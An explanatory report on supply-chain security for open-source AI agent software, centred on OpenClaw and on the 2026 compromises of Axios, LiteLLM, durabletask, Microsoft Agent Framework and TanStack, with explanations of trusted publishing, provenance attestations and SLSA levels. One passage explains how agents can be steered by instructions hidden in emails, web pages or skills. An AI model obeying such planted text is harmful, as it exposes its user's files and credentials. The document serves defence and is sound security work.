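# Supply-chain provenance of open-source AI agent software

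## What agent software is made of and how it is installed

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, files and online accounts so that the model can carry out tasks. The program's supply chain is everything its code passes through between its developers and the user's computer: the source repository, the outside code it builds on, the machines that build the download, the site that hosts it, and the command that fetches it. Provenance is a verifiable record of where, from what source and by what process the download was built. Many agents are open source, so anyone may read, copy and alter their code, but this does not guarantee that anyone has read the particular copy a user installs.

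### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025 under the name WhatsApp Relay. According to OpenClaw, it was then called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's language model Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. It became Moltbot in late January 2026 and OpenClaw within days. In February, Steinberger announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. The foundation is now a US non-profit with paid maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code. OpenClaw counts OpenAI among its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

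The project's developers keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports approximately 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks), 81,000 forks (copies under other people's accounts) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) by 26 August 2026. Stars measure attention, but the number of commits is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the program, since it averages nearly 300 a day since the first release.

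Version 2.0 came out four days after that count. It contained over 16,000 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer has accepted), roughly half of all those OpenClaw had ever merged. They came from 933 contributors, 569 of them new. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, most within a day or two of the previous one. A week-long outside review of one of those releases would have ended after users had moved on to a later one.

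### From the repository to the registry

The supply chain starts in the repository, which holds the source code and its history. Maintainers can change the code there directly. Anyone else can propose a change, and a stranger's change can bring a problem into the program if the maintainer who merges it doesn't spot it. At OpenClaw, contributors' own AI agents write many of the proposed changes, and the maintainers use AI tools to help review them.

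Most programmers write only part of their software themselves and import the rest as packages, which are units of code published in a public store called a registry. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that a project needs is called a dependency. It is direct if the project names it and transitive if it is included only because another dependency needs it. OpenClaw, written mostly in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, gets its dependencies from npm. By the project's own count, a fresh installation brought in 645 packages in February 2026 and 300 in late May, after the developers had moved optional features into plugins. Anyone who can publish a new version of one of these packages can put code on users' machines, even if the users don't know the package exists.

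In early 2026, an attacker stole the npm publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used package for sending web requests, and published a malicious version. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that this version reached OpenClaw installations, and that a security product found traces of the malicious code having run on users' machines. No one had tampered with OpenClaw's repository. Such credentials are often tokens, strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password, and a copied token works as well as the original.

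The next link is the build pipeline, the automated jobs that test a project, turn its source into a package and publish the result. Users run the pipeline's output, which for OpenClaw in late May was a compressed archive of 9,082 files. The people who can change the code at this point include whoever can edit the jobs, whoever operates the machines, the suppliers of the build tools, and anyone who has stolen the pipeline's token. Hashes and digital signatures help limit what they can do. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the fingerprint, so matching hashes show that two files are the same. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the file was signed with a particular key, so its reliability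 depends on how well the owner guards that key.

Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a maintainer signs the tag that marks the exact commit for a release, and the publishing job checks the signature before it fetches the code. A person must also approve publication, and permission to edit the repository does not include permission to give that approval. The project never reuses a version number or replaces a published release.

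Under the same policy, OpenClaw does not publish a release if its dependencies contain known malware, which is code written to do harm. If they contain a vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit, the project records it and publishes anyway, whatever the severity, leaving the fix for a later version.

The pipeline publishes the package to the npm registry, which stores it under a name and a version. A movable label, "latest", marks the version that most users receive. Anyone who controls the project's publishing account can add a version, and GitHub, which also operates the registry, could in principle alter what it serves.

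OpenClaw's maintainers review dependency changes in a lockfile, which records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every dependency. OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* explains that the package published to the registry contains no lockfile, partly because the current version of npm no longer supports shipping one, and that npm works out the main program's dependencies afresh on each user's computer. Two people who install the same OpenClaw release a week apart can therefore get different code.

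### The install command

The README in OpenClaw's repository recommends a single command that downloads a script from the project's website and runs it immediately. Most users will never read the script. Anyone who controls the website or its domain name can therefore change what the command runs, even if the repository and the registry are secure.

The script checks for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and installs it if necessary. It uses the Homebrew package manager on a Mac and the distributor NodeSource on most Linux systems. It installs Git, the version-control tool, in much the same way. By default it then installs the latest OpenClaw package from npm. A newcomer who runs one command therefore gets code from the OpenClaw website, npm, one or two system distributors and the publishers of hundreds of dependencies.

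OpenClaw also offers stricter ways to install it. A second script downloads one fixed version of Node.js and checks its SHA-256 hash. Users can also have the installer build the program from source at a commit they specify by its full 40-character hash, using the dependency versions recorded in the lockfile. The full commit hash prevents the installer from using a branch of the same name instead, but it doesn't protect users who copied the hash from the wrong source.

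Installing an npm package can be dangerous because the package may carry scripts that run during installation. According to Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, almost every worm and credential stealer that has hit npm since late 2025 ran at that point, before any application code had loaded. In July 2026 GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them. OpenClaw's installer allows them only for OpenClaw's own package, but on npm 11.15 and earlier it leaves the older behaviour in place. Even on npm 12, a malicious dependency can act once the agent starts and loads it.

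### The running agent

Once installed, OpenClaw runs as a background service, the Gateway, which links the language model to the user's chat apps and tools. An ordinary program would mostly stay unchanged until its next update, but an agent keeps acquiring new material. Most often this is a skill, an add-on that combines written instructions with optional code and dependencies. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, held more than 5,700 skills from outside authors when *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) described it. The paper argues that the security boundary now includes all of these skills as well as OpenClaw's own code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) adds that skills and the scripts around them may fetch dependencies without fixed versions while the agent is running. The people who could change the code therefore include every skill's author and the developers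 of its dependencies.

A malicious library on a laptop is already serious, since it usually runs with all the rights of the user who started the program. An agent makes this worse by bringing many kinds of access together in one program. JFrog's *Giving OpenClaw The Keys to Your Kingdom?* lists what the agent needs to work: access to files, permission to run commands, keys to online services, and the network. The tokens that let it into email or Slack are typically long-lived and may be stored as plain text in its configuration files. JFrog sells supply-chain security products and has an interest in alarming readers, but its list describes how such an assistant works, and an assistant can't answer mail without access to it. Running commands and sending data out are also part of the agent's normal work, so theft is harder to tell from ordinary use.

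The other difference is that an attacker doesn't have to change the code. An agent takes in text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and chat messages, and a language model can't reliably distinguish material it should process from instructions it should follow. According to the README, users should treat incoming messages as untrusted, and tools in the main session run directly on the user's computer unless the user sets up a sandbox that limits what they can access. Dhaval Shah of the security company ReversingLabs argues that attackers no longer need to write malware, only persuasive English. That is an overstatement, since many of the attacks on npm used conventional malware, but it is true of skills, whose instructions are plain text that the model treats as guidance.

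OpenClaw's defences assume that the installed software has not been tampered with. Its security guide covers setups with one trusted operator per Gateway, and OpenClaw also treats anyone who can modify the Gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. A tampered package running under the user's account can usually modify that configuration, so under the project's own rules it has the same standing as the owner. Settings inside the program cannot be relied on to restrict it.

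### Version numbers

Users often take a program's version number as a hint of how finished it is. The most common convention is Semantic Versioning (SemVer), in which versions have the form major.minor.patch. Developers raise the major number for changes that break other people's code, the minor number for compatible additions and the patch number for compatible fixes. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* says that versions beginning with 0 are for initial development, when "Anything MAY change at any time," so an update may break other people's code even if the major number stays the same. It also advises that software already used in production should probably be at 1.0.0.

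Developers do not follow that advice closely. Decan and Mens (2021), in *Lost in Zero Space*, examined about 1.6 million packages in four registries, using data up to December 2019. The latest version began with 0 for 92.4% of packages in Cargo (Rust), 42.5% in npm and 30% in Packagist (PHP). These differences are too large to reflect maturity alone. npm's share was 85.5% in 2014 and fell after npm's developers changed the default version for new packages from 0.1.0 to 1.0.0. Packages below 1.0.0 also released updates about as often as the rest. Decan and Mens conclude that the version number is a poor guide to maturity. Their data predate today's agents and exclude PyPI, but nothing about agents suggests that their developers choose version numbers more carefully.

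OpenClaw bases its version numbers on the calendar instead of following SemVer's convention. Under SemVer, 2026 would be the major version of a program less than a year old. In spring 2026 its versions were dates, and an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Release policy* gave the form as year, month and day. The current form is year, month and a counter, so 2026.9.6 is a release from the September 2026 series, and the 6 is not the day. The late-August release called "2.0" is officially 2026.8.1.

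SemVer covers whether an update will break other code, not whether it is secure. An attacker who takes over a package can publish under any unused version number. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, was at version 1.26 when attackers hijacked it.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether they can trust a program like this tend to run four questions together.

Users may not have found the project they meant to install. OpenClaw's old names remained in circulation after it was renamed, and JFrog describes attackers copying domains, social media accounts and repositories. One result was a trojan, a harmful program posing as a useful one, in the form of an extension named "ClawdBot Agent" for the code editor VS Code. The real team had never published an extension. Copies made without ill intent can also confuse users. A personal fork of the repository from late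 August has the official README, including the install commands, and a history of 80,789 commits. The clearest signs that it is a copy are the account name in its address and its count of zero stars.

A package's name and registry can both be correct even when the project's maintainers did not release it. In the Axios attack, someone who had stolen the maintainer's credentials published a version under the correct name on the correct registry, so checking the spelling of the package's name would not have detected the attack.

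A package may also differ from its source. Someone who tampers with a build can produce a harmful package from clean code, and the project's genuine account will publish it. Reading the repository does not reveal the tampering. A quick comparison of the package with the source doesn't either, because untampered builds also translate and bundle the code. OpenClaw's build, for example, includes a modified copy of an outside archiving package.

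Finally, a package can come from the right project, be released by the right people, and match its source exactly, but still be unsafe because the source has a vulnerability. ReversingLabs notes that OpenClaw drew three high-impact security advisories in three days in early February 2026.

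## Who can publish a release in a project's name

The Axios attack worked because the registry accepted an upload from someone who held the maintainer's credentials. Anyone who presents the right credential has authority to publish, meaning the registry will accept their new version under the package's existing name. The registry does not check who wrote the code and does not normally compare the upload with the project's repository.

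A contributor whose change is accepted into OpenClaw does not gain the right to publish a release, and someone can publish a package without having written any of its code. The repository's owners decide what goes into the source code, while the registry keeps its own list of the accounts and jobs that may upload releases. A package's page usually links to a repository, but the link shows only where the source is supposed to be. An attacker who uploads a malicious version can leave the link unchanged.

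Someone who controls a project's repository can still gain control of its package. Many projects publish from automated jobs in the repository, so an attacker who takes over a GitHub account with enough rights may be able to start those jobs or read the credentials they use.

### Accounts, tokens and two-factor login

The simplest way to publish is to log in to the registry as a maintainer. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. PyPI has required it of everyone who publishes since the start of 2024, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI also recommends security keys, which resist phishing, and advises maintainers to protect their GitHub and email accounts the same way. An attacker who controls a maintainer's email can often reset the passwords of other accounts.

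An automated job can't tap a security key, so projects create a token on the registry's website and store it where the job can read it. The registry treats an upload with that token as coming from someone who has already logged in, and asks for no second factor. These tokens usually work until someone revokes them, so a thief can use one long after a break-in that nobody noticed. This is why compulsory two-factor login did not prevent the PyPI compromises of spring 2026.

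GitHub has begun to phase out the npm tokens that let a publisher skip two-factor login. It deprecated them in the same July 2026 notice that ended automatic install scripts.

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware in a popular package collects tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to put malware into more packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, describes one such chain from May 2026. A week after the compromise of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, attackers used credentials from it to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, from a verified publisher's account.

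### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a check on which build job is asking to publish. For a project that builds on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and publishes to PyPI, it works like this:

1. A maintainer logs in to PyPI and registers the job that may publish. The registration names the repository, its owner and the workflow, which is the file that defines the job. It can also name an environment, a group of settings on GitHub that can require a person's approval before the job runs.
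2. When the release job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, the workflow and the service that is meant to receive it. The underlying standard is OpenID Connect, usually shortened to OIDC.
3. The job sends the statement to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, checks that the statement is meant for PyPI and has not expired, and compares the details with the registration.
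4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that works only for the registered project and expires after 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the package with that token.

With trusted publishing, a project no longer has to keep a PyPI password or token in its build system, so someone who steals the secrets stored there can't use them on PyPI. PyPI's spring 2026 guidance listed GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported platforms. Trusted publishing can also produce signed records of how a release was published. If a project normally has these records and a new release lacks them, users have reason to be suspicious.

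Registering a trusted publisher does not cancel tokens that the project created earlier. Until the maintainers delete those tokens, an attacker who finds one can still use it to upload from any computer.

Trusted publishing tells the registry which job is uploading a package, but not whether the code is safe. According to Microsoft's analysis of an attack on AsyncAPI, an open-source project for describing how programs exchange messages, a badly configured job ran code from an outsider's proposed change, which exposed the GitHub access token of the project's bot account. The attacker used that token to push code to branches that publish automatically. AsyncAPI's genuine release jobs then published the malicious packages using the short-lived identities that trusted publishing depends on, so the attacker never needed a registry credential.

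If a release job has permission to request an identity token, any program running in it, including malware, can usually request one too. A project gets the full benefit of these tokens only if it runs the publishing step separately from tests, scanners and other outside code.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models. Some agent frameworks depend on it, so people can have it installed without choosing it. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. Both searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own.

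The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer give the fullest account of the cause in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The project's build pipeline used Trivy without fixing which version it fetched. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and a malicious copy ran during one of LiteLLM's scans. Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment held the tokens for publishing to PyPI and to two stores of container images, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them.

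The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without using LiteLLM's pipeline, and the company found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company's running notice about the incident, at first suggested that someone might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. It later attributed the release to an exposed token, which is more convincing because PyPI gives the same explanation.

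Published figures differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI, which quarantined the packages to stop people from installing them, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. LiteLLM's figure is probably too low, because PyPI's timeline puts the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected.

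PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in that time. This direct count is better than an estimate from average traffic, but it doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with rights over LiteLLM's repositories. Proulx (2026), a researcher at Boost Security, found that they used it to close the public warning about the malware, deface 15 repositories and make 70 private ones public. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, recorded the closure at 13:03 UTC in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), along with hundreds of bots flooding the discussion. LiteLLM's assurance that its GitHub repository "was not compromised" seems right about the code, but users could not rely on the project's discussion page during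 the attack either.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source code. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that separates the stages. The project also adopted trusted publishing. CircleCI was not on PyPI's list of supported platforms, and the company planned to publish from GitHub Actions instead.

### durabletask, May 2026

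Microsoft's durabletask is a Python package for programs that run long, multi-step tasks, often on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 19 May 2026 attackers uploaded versions 1.4.1, 1.4.2 and 1.4.3 to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, found no tag, release or build run in Microsoft's repository matching any of them. The attackers had the real publishing credentials and bypassed the pipeline. Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew the versions.

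Anyone could have seen the mismatch by comparing the versions on PyPI with the tags on GitHub, but installers such as pip do not make that comparison. Corgea, another security company, points out that the malicious packages still linked to Microsoft's genuine repository. A user who followed the link to check the code would have read clean source code, not the code in the new release.

Corgea, citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, attributes the uploads to a stolen PyPI token. According to the cloud security company Wiz, cited in VPN Central's *Microsoft DurableTask Python Package Hit by TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers got the token by taking over a GitHub account with access to a repository that stored it as a secret, a value that GitHub passes to automated jobs. Researchers attribute the attack to a group they call TeamPCP, and Snyk attributes the LiteLLM attack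 to the same group.

After the packages were withdrawn, StepSecurity found in June that attackers had again used the GitHub account of the contributor whose credentials were used in the May attack, this time to plant malicious files in a Microsoft repository. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. It also reports a claim by outside researchers, which Microsoft did not confirm, that the company had apparently not replaced the secrets stolen in May. One of the 73 repositories held a component that other companies use in their build jobs to deploy software to Azure, and jobs that relied on it stopped working. Microsoft's spokesperson said the company had removed some repositories while it investigated and had notified a small number of customers.

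### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

The main Python package of Microsoft Agent Framework is called agent-framework. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), written for Wiz, reports that an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, to PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026. PyPI quarantined it 31 minutes later, which stopped people from installing that version but did not stop the attacker from publishing others. Two minutes after the quarantine, at 21:08, the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2. PyPI removed this version in about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

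The package is a meta-package, which mainly installs other packages. Both malicious versions installed the genuine core of version 1.26.0, so programs built on the framework kept working and their developers had no reason to suspect anything. The added code ran every time Python started in the affected environment, even for programs unrelated to agents. It collected credentials from the machine and sent them to an outside address.

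The malware also tried to obtain new credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, it requested short-lived identity tokens from Azure and Microsoft's build service, and version 1.26.2 also requested them from GitHub Actions. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* notes that any GitHub job with permission to request such a token was a target. Release jobs that use trusted publishing need this permission. StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempted the requests and that nobody had confirmed any service issued a token.

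The number of victims is uncertain. The package normally gets about 190,000 downloads a month, and TechRadar estimated from the daily average that people had downloaded the malicious versions around 150 times. That estimate assumes that traffic was average at that hour and that every download fetched the newest version. It is far below LiteLLM's 119,000, mainly because LiteLLM has several hundred times as many weekly downloads. LiteLLM's malicious versions were also available for about four times as long.

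Microsoft's fullest public statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), came on 25 November. Taylor, a product architect at the company, wrote that someone had uploaded the two versions "without authorization". The malicious code was in the published packages and not in the repository, and the framework's other Python packages and its .NET version were unaffected. Taylor told users to treat any machine that had installed either version as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean image. Users also had to look for copies in caches, container images and internal mirrors, because removing the versions from PyPI does not delete those copies. Taylor told everyone else to stay on version 1.26.0 until further notice. The repository was still offline as a precaution, and Taylor could not say when it would return.

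Taylor did not explain how the attacker had gained the right to publish, and Help Net Security noted that none of the security companies' early reports did either. Two press accounts that draw on the technology site The Register differ. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) says researchers suspect that someone took over an account with permission to publish the package. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* blames unauthorised access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Microsoft's statement does not support or rule out either version.

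The known facts fit a stolen PyPI token, a hijacked PyPI account, or a release job that someone misused to add code during the build. Microsoft found the repository clean, which makes it less likely that the attacker changed the source code and left the change there, but doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Until Microsoft publishes the cause, users can't tell whether it has blocked the method the attacker used, which is a good reason to follow Taylor's advice and stay on version 1.26.0.

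### What the safeguards would have changed

Two-factor login would probably have made little difference to the uploads themselves. PyPI already required it, and the attackers on LiteLLM and durabletask used tokens that bypass it. It might have helped earlier in the durabletask attack, when the attackers took over a contributor's GitHub account, but that depends on how they did so. A second factor is checked at login, so it doesn't stop an attacker who steals a token or a logged-in session from someone's computer.

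If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing and deleted its old token, the malicious scanner would have found no PyPI credential to copy. But if every step had still run in one environment with permission to request an identity, the scanner could have requested one and published with it. The separate stages in the new pipeline are therefore as important as the change of credential.

For durabletask, trusted publishing would have removed the token from the repository's secrets, so the attackers could not have used it to upload directly to PyPI. They would still have had the GitHub account. Depending on the account's permissions, they might have changed the release workflow or started it with malicious code, as the AsyncAPI attacker did. That would have left a commit and a build run in Microsoft's repository, where its staff could have noticed them, whereas the actual attack left no release record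 there.

Human approval could have stopped the AsyncAPI releases, since the attacker's changes reached users without anyone agreeing to publish them. PyPI recommends a GitHub setting that makes the release job wait for a reviewer, similar to the approval step in OpenClaw's release policy. But this approval covers only releases that go through the build platform. The attackers on LiteLLM and durabletask uploaded straight to the registry, so a reviewer on GitHub would never have received a request.

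Staged publishing moves the approval to the registry. In December 2025, GitHub announced plans to add it to npm. A new version would wait in a queue, and users couldn't install it until one of the package's owners approved it with two-factor login. Someone with a stolen token could then upload a new version but not release it. An equivalent on PyPI would probably have kept both the LiteLLM and the durabletask uploads from reaching users, unless the attackers also controlled an owner's PyPI account.

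How well approval works, though, depends on how carefully approvers check each request. An unexpected request at night is easy to reject. But a project that releases every day or two, as OpenClaw did before version 2.0, sends its approvers many legitimate requests, and a malicious change that arrives through the normal pipeline would look much like the rest.

The Agent Framework case is harder to judge because Microsoft has not given the cause. If the attacker had a stolen token, trusted publishing or staged publishing might have prevented the attack. If the attacker controlled the release job, only the approval step could have stopped it. Whatever the cause, PyPI would have prevented version 1.26.2 if it had suspended all uploads to the project as soon as it quarantined one version. PyPI detected this attack quickly compared with the one on LiteLLM, but the attacker needed only two minutes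 to publish again.

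## Provenance records and what they prove

The malicious versions of durabletask linked to Microsoft's genuine repository, but a link doesn't prove where a package came from. A provenance record identifies the machine that built a package, the source it used and the build process it followed, in a form that outsiders can verify.

Provenance is different from integrity, authenticity and safety, though people often confuse them. Integrity means that a file has not changed since a certain point, which a matching hash is enough to show. Authenticity means that the named signer did sign the file. Safety means that the code does no harm. An intact, authentic package can still be dangerous. Santos-Grueiro notes in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of five registries, that npm signs every release with the registry's own key. The malicious Axios versions therefore reached users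 unaltered and with a genuine npm signature.

Provenance records how a file was produced, but it does not make the file safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Provenance gives developers a verifiable link to the source and build instructions, which they still have to read to decide whether to trust the package.

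### Inside an attestation

An attestation is a signed statement about a package. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the usual format for provenance, in which a signed envelope holds a statement that follows a general template called in-toto. The table shows the main fields for @tanstack/history 1.161.9, a version of a TanStack npm package that attackers published in May 2026.

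| Field | Value | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| Package | @tanstack/history 1.161.9, with the file's hash | The statement covers this exact file and no other |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Which service ran the build |
| Repository | TanStack/router | Where the project keeps the source |
| Commit | The hash of one commit | Which state of the source the job started from |
| Workflow | release.yml on the main branch | Which instructions the service followed |

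The format can also record the build's parameters, its environment variables and the hashes of its dependencies. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* adds the date a public log recorded the attestation.

The commit named in a provenance record may not be the exact one that was built. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compare them with the published files. They found that some release tools edit the source, for example to raise the version number, and commit the edit before publishing. The provenance then names the commit that started the job instead of the edited one. A commit also doesn't prove who wrote the code, human or AI. The TanStack attacker's commit carried an invented author, "claude", with a GitHub address, although Anthropic's model had nothing to do with it.

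Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a build job sign an attestation without a permanent key:

1. The job creates a new pair of keys and asks its build platform for an identity token, the same kind of signed statement that trusted publishing uses.
2. The job sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow.
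3. The job signs the attestation with the secret key and then discards the key.
4. Rekor, a public log built so that nobody can quietly alter old entries, records the signature and the date.
5. The registry publishes the attestation alongside the package.

Maintainers therefore have no long-lived signing key to lose. Trail of Bits, a security company, helped build PyPI's version, and its *Attestations* (2024) presents that version as a replacement for PGP signatures, an older scheme that required each maintainer to look after a key. PyPI no longer supports PGP. The public log also helps if an attacker breaks into the registry, since a swapped package would not match its logged attestation.

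To check an attestation, a tool hashes the downloaded file, compares the result with the hash in the statement, and then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. These steps show only that some workflow signed the file. The tool still has to compare the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones the user expects, which the user or the tool has to know in advance.

When attackers offer an impostor package under a familiar name, an installer can use provenance to detect the swap only if it requires the provenance to name the real project's repository. An impostor can't produce such provenance. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that npm's and PyPI's attestations identify the builder, not the registry that served the file, so they don't directly show whether a package came from a company's private registry or a public one.

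Requiring exactly the same signing identity for every release works badly. Santos-Grueiro took 165 packages with at least two signed releases and tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the identity changes. The rule flagged 75.8% of them, largely because the certificate names the branch or tag, so a project that builds each release from its own tag has a new identity each time. When the rule ignored the branch and tag, it flagged 13.9%. Users who set up such a check should require the same repository and workflow file but accept any tag.

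### SLSA's levels

A provenance record can contain the same fields whether it comes from a well-protected build service or a careless one. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades how far users can rely on a build and its provenance. Its *Build* specification defines three levels above zero, and each includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | Requirement it adds | What it guards against |
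|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The build platform automatically produces provenance naming the builder, the process and the main inputs | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that is missing from the public repository |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, and users check that it is authentic | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

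Under SLSA, provenance at level 1 (L1) may be unsigned, and anyone can forge it. Forging it at L2 takes a deliberate attack, though that attack may be easy. Forging it at L3 requires exploiting a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit.

SLSA's build levels do not cover how changes entered the source code. An early draft of SLSA had a single scale that included the source, but version 1.0 dropped that part to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2 brought it back as a separate Source Track, which grades the evidence about how each commit entered the repository: whether the project protected the branch, whether the change met its review requirements, and which accounts took part. According to SLSA's summary of version 1.2, level 2 of this track focuses on the history and provenance of changes, and level 3 focuses on technical controls that the project enforces continuously.

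### From valid provenance to trust

It is tempting to conclude from a valid attestation that a package is trustworthy. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The attestation is genuine and belongs to the file the user downloaded.
2. It names the project's own repository and release workflow.
3. The workflow ran only the code that the project meant it to run.
4. The source at that commit is what the maintainers intended to release.
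5. What the maintainers intended to release does no harm.

A user can verify cryptographically that an attestation is genuine and compare names to check that it points to the right project. Any further claim requires other evidence. A build platform at SLSA Build L3 supports the claim that nothing else interfered with the workflow, and Source Track records support the claim that the maintainers agreed to the code. No SLSA level shows that the code is harmless.

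### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack's release workflow published its libraries to npm through trusted publishing, with provenance. On 11 May 2026 an attacker used that workflow to publish 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. The fullest account is TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the company's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote the same day.

The attacker began by proposing a change to TanStack. One of the project's automated jobs measured how proposals affected the size of its packages, and it ran outsiders' code with access intended for the project's own jobs. A separate test job waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came, but the size check needed no approval. The attacker's code ran in the size check and placed tampered files in the cache, a store of downloaded dependencies that a repository's jobs share to save time. Two minutes later, the attacker reduced the proposal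 to an empty change and closed it, but the tampered files stayed in the cache.

Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the tampered files. Because the job had permission to request an identity token for publishing, the malware could take that token and upload packages to npm itself, so the attacker never needed an npm password or npm token. A second merge started another run, which published the second set. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory for the incident, confirms that the uploads used TanStack's legitimate publishing identity and that the attacker had not modified the release workflow.

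The malware ran during installation, stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote logins, and republished itself in other packages that the victim maintained. According to SLSA's analysis, the worm reached more than 170 packages, including those of the French AI company Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. It also affected Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company further along the chain. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intruders got into its GitHub environment, but its investigation found no access to customers' production systems.

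TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders. Linsley's timeline puts the public report at around 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first set of uploads and 24 minutes after the second, though he also gives the gap as about 20 minutes. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the versions themselves, because npm doesn't allow it when other packages depend on them, so they had to mark them as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

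A user who checked the attestations on these packages would have found nothing wrong. The signatures were genuine, the hashes matched, and the repository, workflow and branch were correct. The packages were still unsafe because the workflow had also run code that nobody at TanStack intended it to run. Tracing the provenance back to the source would not have revealed this either, because the recorded commit came from an ordinary merge and the malicious code was never in the main branch.

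### What level 3 would have blocked

According to several reports, the malicious packages carried valid Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the build platform did not meet L3. npm's built-in provenance reaches L2, which requires a hosted platform and authenticated provenance but not isolation between builds. SLSA lists three L3 rules that the attack violated: a build must not be able to plant false entries in another build's cache, access the platform's secrets, or affect the environment of a later build. A platform that enforced these rules would have blocked this attack route.

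SLSA's developers have an interest in showing that their standard would have worked, but TanStack's account supports them on the cache. According to Linsley, the attack needed all three weaknesses (the job that ran outsiders' code, the shared cache and the exposed identity token), and L3 rules out two of them. Users would still have had to tell an L2 attestation from an L3 one. Valid attestations at the two levels look much alike, so a user has to know which level the named builder achieves.

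On GitHub, a project reaches SLSA L3 by building with a shared workflow instead of writing its own. According to SLSA, this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. This is still an improvement because one well-guarded workflow is easier to inspect than thousands of private ones, but an attacker who took over the shared workflow could affect every project that uses it.

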